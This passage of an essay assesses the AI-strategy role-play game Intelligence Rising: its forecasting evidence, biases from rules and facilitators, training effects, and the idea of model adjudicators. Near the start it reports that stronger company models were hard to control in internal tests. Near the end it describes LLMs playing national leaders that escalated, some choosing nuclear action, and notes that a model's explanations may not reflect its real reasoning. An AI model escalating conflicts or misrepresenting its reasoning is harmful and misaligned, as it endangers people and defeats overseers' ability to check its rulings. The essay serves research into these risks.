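The parallel for delayed deployment is less clear. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these stronger models had been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

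No team in the 43 games had held RTAI back over such concerns. The comparison is loose, because these models may fall well short of RTAI and a company that delays a model's public release can still use it to build the next one and stay in the race. The reports also describe pressure from employees, which the game barely represents because a typical company team has only two or three players and no staff who could object.

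## How far can such a game inform AI governance?

A government or company could use Intelligence Rising to predict what its rivals will do, to find possibilities it has overlooked, or to train its staff. Each use needs different evidence. Predictions have to come true reasonably often. An overlooked possibility can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, and training has to change what players do afterwards.

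### Predicting decisions

Avin and colleagues argue that role-play has a good record in forecasting and suits the subject of AI strategy. They take three conditions for using it from a 1996 essay by Edward Parson:

- Important outcomes depend on how several decision-makers react to one another.
- The choices open to them are unclear.
- Many complex organisations may have to work together.

They take two more from *Role Playing* (2001), in which the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong recommends the method when the parties are in conflict and large changes are likely.

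A race to build advanced AI meets all five conditions. However, Armstrong also says that role-play forecasts best when only a few parties interact, ideally two, a condition Avin and colleagues don't list. His example of a role-play with many parties is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where people play the states, interest groups and politicians that choose an American party's presidential candidate. In 12 contests for which opinion polls were also available, the convention and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times. Intelligence Rising has four teams, so it falls between a two-sided negotiation and a convention.

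The main forecasting evidence in the 2020 paper is that people predict decisions in conflicts badly when they only imagine themselves in the other side's position, and much better when they act the conflict out. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) gives figures for nine conflicts. Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think through each party's position and predict its decision. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the roles reached the real decision 60% of the time.

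An earlier experiment shows how such tests work. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared role-play with the predictions of game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and with the unaided judgement of people who mostly had no special knowledge. He used six real conflicts:

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
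| Artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| An appliance maker offers to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and team owners divide revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's board considers new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board hears that it should withdraw a product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
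| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The role-players, mostly university students, read a description of their role and then of the conflict. They negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time, typically within 90 minutes, then matched their result to a decision from a list of three to six. Other participants chose from the same list without role-playing.

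Knowing the roles does not seem to improve predictions by itself. In two of these conflicts, Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people who were only making predictions, and their answers were almost identical to those of people without the descriptions. Role-play's advantage therefore probably came from the interaction. One person finds it hard to work out how a rival will respond to an offer, how the first side will respond to that, and so on, while a group acting out the roles produces these responses as it plays.

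These results are encouraging, but the studies overlap. Green took the role-play results for four of his six conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work. His follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), covered eight conflicts and found that role-play was right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students' unaided judgement. Five of those eight conflicts came from earlier research, so the similar percentages are not separate confirmations.

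The choice of conflicts may also make role-play look more accurate than it is. Armstrong warns that researchers who use past events may pick the ones that would surprise experts. This may have happened with the artists and the supermarkets, where unaided judgement did far worse than guessing. Of the five cases in his chapter, only the football dispute was still unresolved when he made the forecast. Six of ten role-plays of that dispute ended in a strike, and the football players did go on strike.

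Published replies to Green's 2002 study dealt largely with whether he had treated game theory fairly. According to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), Bolton objected to how Green had tested game theory and argued that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of it. Armstrong replied in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the design had favoured the game theorists, but he was not a neutral judge, since the study used his data. Green maintained in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of the objections changed his preference for role-play.

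For AI governance, it matters more whether the method still works when a game covers a decade of invented technology. The experiments took the parties, their aims and the possible decisions from a real dispute, and the players had to predict one choice. Intelligence Rising's players can attempt almost anything, and each turn starts from the results of the last. CSER's exercises last five to seven rounds. If a game had a 60% chance of getting the main decision right in each round, independently of the others, it would have an 8% chance of getting all five right and a 3% chance of getting all seven right. In practice, one early mistake could put the players in a situation that the real decision-makers never face.

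The game also mixes human choices with facts about technology. Students can show how two sides might bargain over an unsafe system, but not whether the system is unsafe, because the facilitator and the dice determine that.

Intelligence Rising could still produce checkable forecasts if its organisers asked narrower questions. Armstrong recommends running about ten sessions on the same situation, five with one written description and five with another, because wording can influence players. For example, if four in five sessions end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of one. He also recommends that each player write down the decision separately, and that several coders who don't know the study's purpose classify any decision that needs interpretation. The organisers could use this method to forecast a single negotiation, such as whether a government and an AI company will agree on military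 use within six months.

Forecasting with such a game might not require senior officials. Armstrong found little evidence that casting matters much, and one review of political role-plays found similar results with experts and novices. This makes players' unfamiliarity with their roles less of a concern, though a one-page dispute over appliances is easier to grasp than the position of a Chinese defence minister. Armstrong is also unsure whether players should do what they would do in the role or what they think the real person would do. He suggests running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

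Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that role-play forecasts were 62% accurate, while forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were 45% accurate. A study of AI treaties could compare the two methods.

Decision-makers also have to believe an accurate forecast for it to be useful. In New Zealand, executives at the electricity company Contact Energy role-played their competitors before a new market opened. The results contradicted what the executives believed about how the companies would behave, so the executives ignored them. A manager later told Green that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had harmed the company.

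### Discovering possibilities

A game can reveal something useful even if it is a poor forecast. In the 2021 game, players lost a promise not to hack while retyping a treaty, and negotiators can check for that mistake however rare it is. Avin and colleagues also cite research showing that role-play in political settings can counter groupthink, in which people discuss only options that are easy to carry out or politically acceptable.

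In the 2025 study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw lessons from patterns that recurred across games. Such a pattern may come from the players, but if it comes from the rules, it only reflects what the designers already believed.

Governments fell behind AI companies in the games partly because the designers meant companies to outpace any government that didn't act early. The limit of two policy actions per turn slowed governments further. The players' choices also played a part, since they could have acted earlier and often used their actions on problems that had already appeared. But the games can't show how much slower real governments are than AI companies, because the designers chose the speed of both.

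The finding that China coordinated more easily with its companies has a similar weakness. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or legal challenges, but they treated full nationalisation as acceptable in China. This may be realistic, but it means China's advantage comes from the facilitators' view of the two political systems.

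The rules also partly explain the broken treaties. The facilitator secretly asked teams whether they would comply or cheat, which may have suggested cheating to a team that had not planned it.

Deployment is harder to explain this way. Teams were free to wait, but the victory conditions rewarded the first team to deploy a safe RTAI system. Suppose a team's system has a 60% chance of being safe now and a 90% chance after another turn of testing, but a rival has a 40% chance of deploying first during that turn. A team that only wants to win has a 60% chance of winning if it deploys now and a 54% chance if it waits. Waiting makes sense only if the rival's chance is below one in three. A team that waits on the last turn can't win, and several teams often reached RTAI then. Real companies may feel similar pressure, but they don't have a fixed last turn.

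The rules probably explain only part of this behavior. Players also poured their resources into research in the early games, before the game had formal conditions for winning. Armstrong's drug company experiment shows that a role alone can change what people do. He asked 83 groups to act as the company's board, and none withdrew the drug. About three-quarters chose to keep marketing it and fight a ban, as the real company had done. When he asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose that option. Players who care about AI safety may likewise deploy a risky system because they are playing an executive, in which case the game reflects how roles in real companies affect decisions.

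Material rewards may add to this effect. HvA, a Dutch university of applied sciences, interviewed players of a different megagame, a role-play with many teams. One player suggested that it is easy to neglect morals when pursuing material goals.

The organisers could separate these explanations by running the same scenario with one rule changed. Some groups could play with victory conditions and others without, or only some could be told when the last turn would come. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by the wargaming researcher Bartels in which this would be an "alternative conditions" game, which compares decisions made in different circumstances. The 43 games included no such comparison.

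### The people who run and play it

The facilitator affects even findings that the written rules don't determine. In the early games, the organisers tried including players who had no AI research capacity and no authority to regulate AI. They found that these players had few options and rarely changed the outcome, and use this to defend a game with only a few powerful actors. But the facilitator decided what a campaigner's protest or an academic's warning achieved, and one with more faith in social movements might have produced the opposite result.

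Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher designed the game, facilitated it, supplied the observations and wrote them up. They shared lessons with one another throughout the four years, so agreement among their accounts is not independent confirmation. They also intend the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. This matters even if they exaggerated nothing, because people who expect AI to be dangerous will tend to find dangerous outcomes plausible when they have to improvise.

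Most players came through word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere and eight entirely online. Players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and many were already interested in AI risk. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators think this may reflect players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

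It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Players who worry about safety should be more cautious than average, which makes their refusal to delay deployment more striking. But they may also expect advanced AI to give its owner enormous power, which would make losing the race look worse. Players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. Players often resisted the idea that one company could grow rich enough to control the future, although the facilitators point to the East India Company as a precedent.

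Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose most of these problems, and the two papers describe several safeguards. Avin and colleagues kept up with AI research to improve the facilitator's judgement, and let players challenge it in debriefs. Debriefs can catch errors that players recognise, but players who share the facilitator's assumptions are unlikely to question them.

For the later study, Saeri had each facilitator list observations separately before they compared notes. That kept one person from dominating the discussion, but it couldn't make their experiences independent or recover details nobody had recorded. Disclosing the bias helps readers treat the findings with caution, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

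Their most useful response is to call for other teams to develop and run AI role-plays, and for games with different audiences in other parts of the world. If designers who disagree about AI risk saw the same behaviour under different rules, that behaviour would be much harder to attribute to one team. RAi UK, a responsible AI programme, has used one megagame and set of scenarios in both Britain and Australia, and has adapted them for data collection. Its scenarios concern misinformation, fairness and trust in AI recommendations, so they don't test Intelligence Rising's findings about races and treaties.

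An easier improvement would be to have one or two outsiders adjudicate Intelligence Rising while a designer explains the rules. Large wargames often have a "white cell", a person or group whose only role is to adjudicate. But Avin warns in his own survey of futures methods that role-play depends heavily on the available expertise and facilitation skills, and few people know enough about AI research, business and international relations to adjudicate well.

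### Training people

The facilitators found, to their surprise, that players' beliefs about AI could change a great deal. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the game made it acceptable to discuss dramatic changes that might seem too speculative in a professional setting. Players became more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, gained some understanding of rival actors' motives, and saw how other teams could ruin a well-intentioned plan.

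The facilitators acknowledge that these are impressions from conversations during and just after play. Lara Mani, who contributed to the online version, and colleagues have been working on a more rigorous study with surveys and interviews. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the study would appear "in due course", and CSER has promised publications based on surveys before and after games. As of December 2026, no results seem to have been published, so the size and duration of any effect remain unknown.

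Role-play can have lasting effects in other settings. Armstrong describes a 1965 experiment by Janis and Mann in which smokers played patients talking with a doctor. They reacted emotionally and smoked less over the long term. Watching a treaty collapse in the game could plausibly make a similar impression on an official.

Players can learn a false lesson from a vivid experience just as well as a true one. The designers sped up AI progress in the game partly so that players would conclude that it might surprise them, and this lesson has held up well. But a player who concludes that the US government can't nationalise an AI company, or that treaties always fail, may only have learned how the facilitator ruled that day. A survey that only measures changes in belief can't distinguish true lessons from false ones. It would also have to test whether players can spot a gap in a treaty or explain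 why a rival might distrust an inspection.

The facilitators' beliefs also changed. They became more worried that an AI race could cause a war, and more willing to accept that China might win one if Western states kept their autonomy. They have seen more games than anyone, but they also decided much of what happened in them, so some of what they learned may reflect assumptions they already held.

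### Could language models take over adjudication?

Facilitating is slow and demanding, so handing some of it to a language model is appealing. A model could apply the same instructions to every group and keep a complete record of its rulings. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), planners can also run many more simulations with models than with people. It would then be practical to change one rule and replay a scenario hundreds of times, but only if models also played the teams, because human players would still need hours for each game.

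Military wargamers face a similar burden. At the US Army War College, teaching games with strict rules and laborious adjudication produced mixed results, according to the college's publication *War Room*. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a November 2025 wargame that used AI in every part of the exercise to test how well people and AI work together.

Escalation is one concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues with five language models. Models acted as national leaders, while another model generated the consequences of their actions, much as a facilitator does. Every model that played a leader escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude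 2, are now far out of date, so the results may not apply to current ones.

The choice of model also matters. *Managing Escalation* cites tests in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The models in these tests were players, but a model adjudicator with similar tendencies could turn a minor cyberattack into a war, which researchers might mistake for a finding about AI races.

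Finding the cause would be difficult. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows where such escalation comes from. Players can question a human facilitator in the debrief, and other people can judge whether the answer makes sense. A model can also explain its ruling, but the explanation may not match what produced the ruling. A model facilitator would also create a conflict of interest in Intelligence Rising, because a Google model could be deciding whether Alphabet's secret project succeeds or whether its AI system is safe.

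A contributor to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that most wargames don't lack precision and warns that technical tools can make results look more accurate than they are. This warning applies strongly to a game about technology that doesn't exist yet. A model could calculate a 63.4% chance that a treaty holds, but there would be no record of similar treaties to base the figure on.

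A safer use would be to give the facilitator a second opinion. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies traditional wargame adjudication to AI judges that grade other systems, cites research by Verga and colleagues on replacing a single AI judge with a panel of different models. The Intelligence Rising team could ask such a panel and several outside experts to rule on the same actions from past games, without showing them the original rulings. If most of them also made nationalisation harder in the United States than in China, the facilitators' ruling would seem less likely to reflect a personal assumption. Agreement among the models alone would be weaker evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text.
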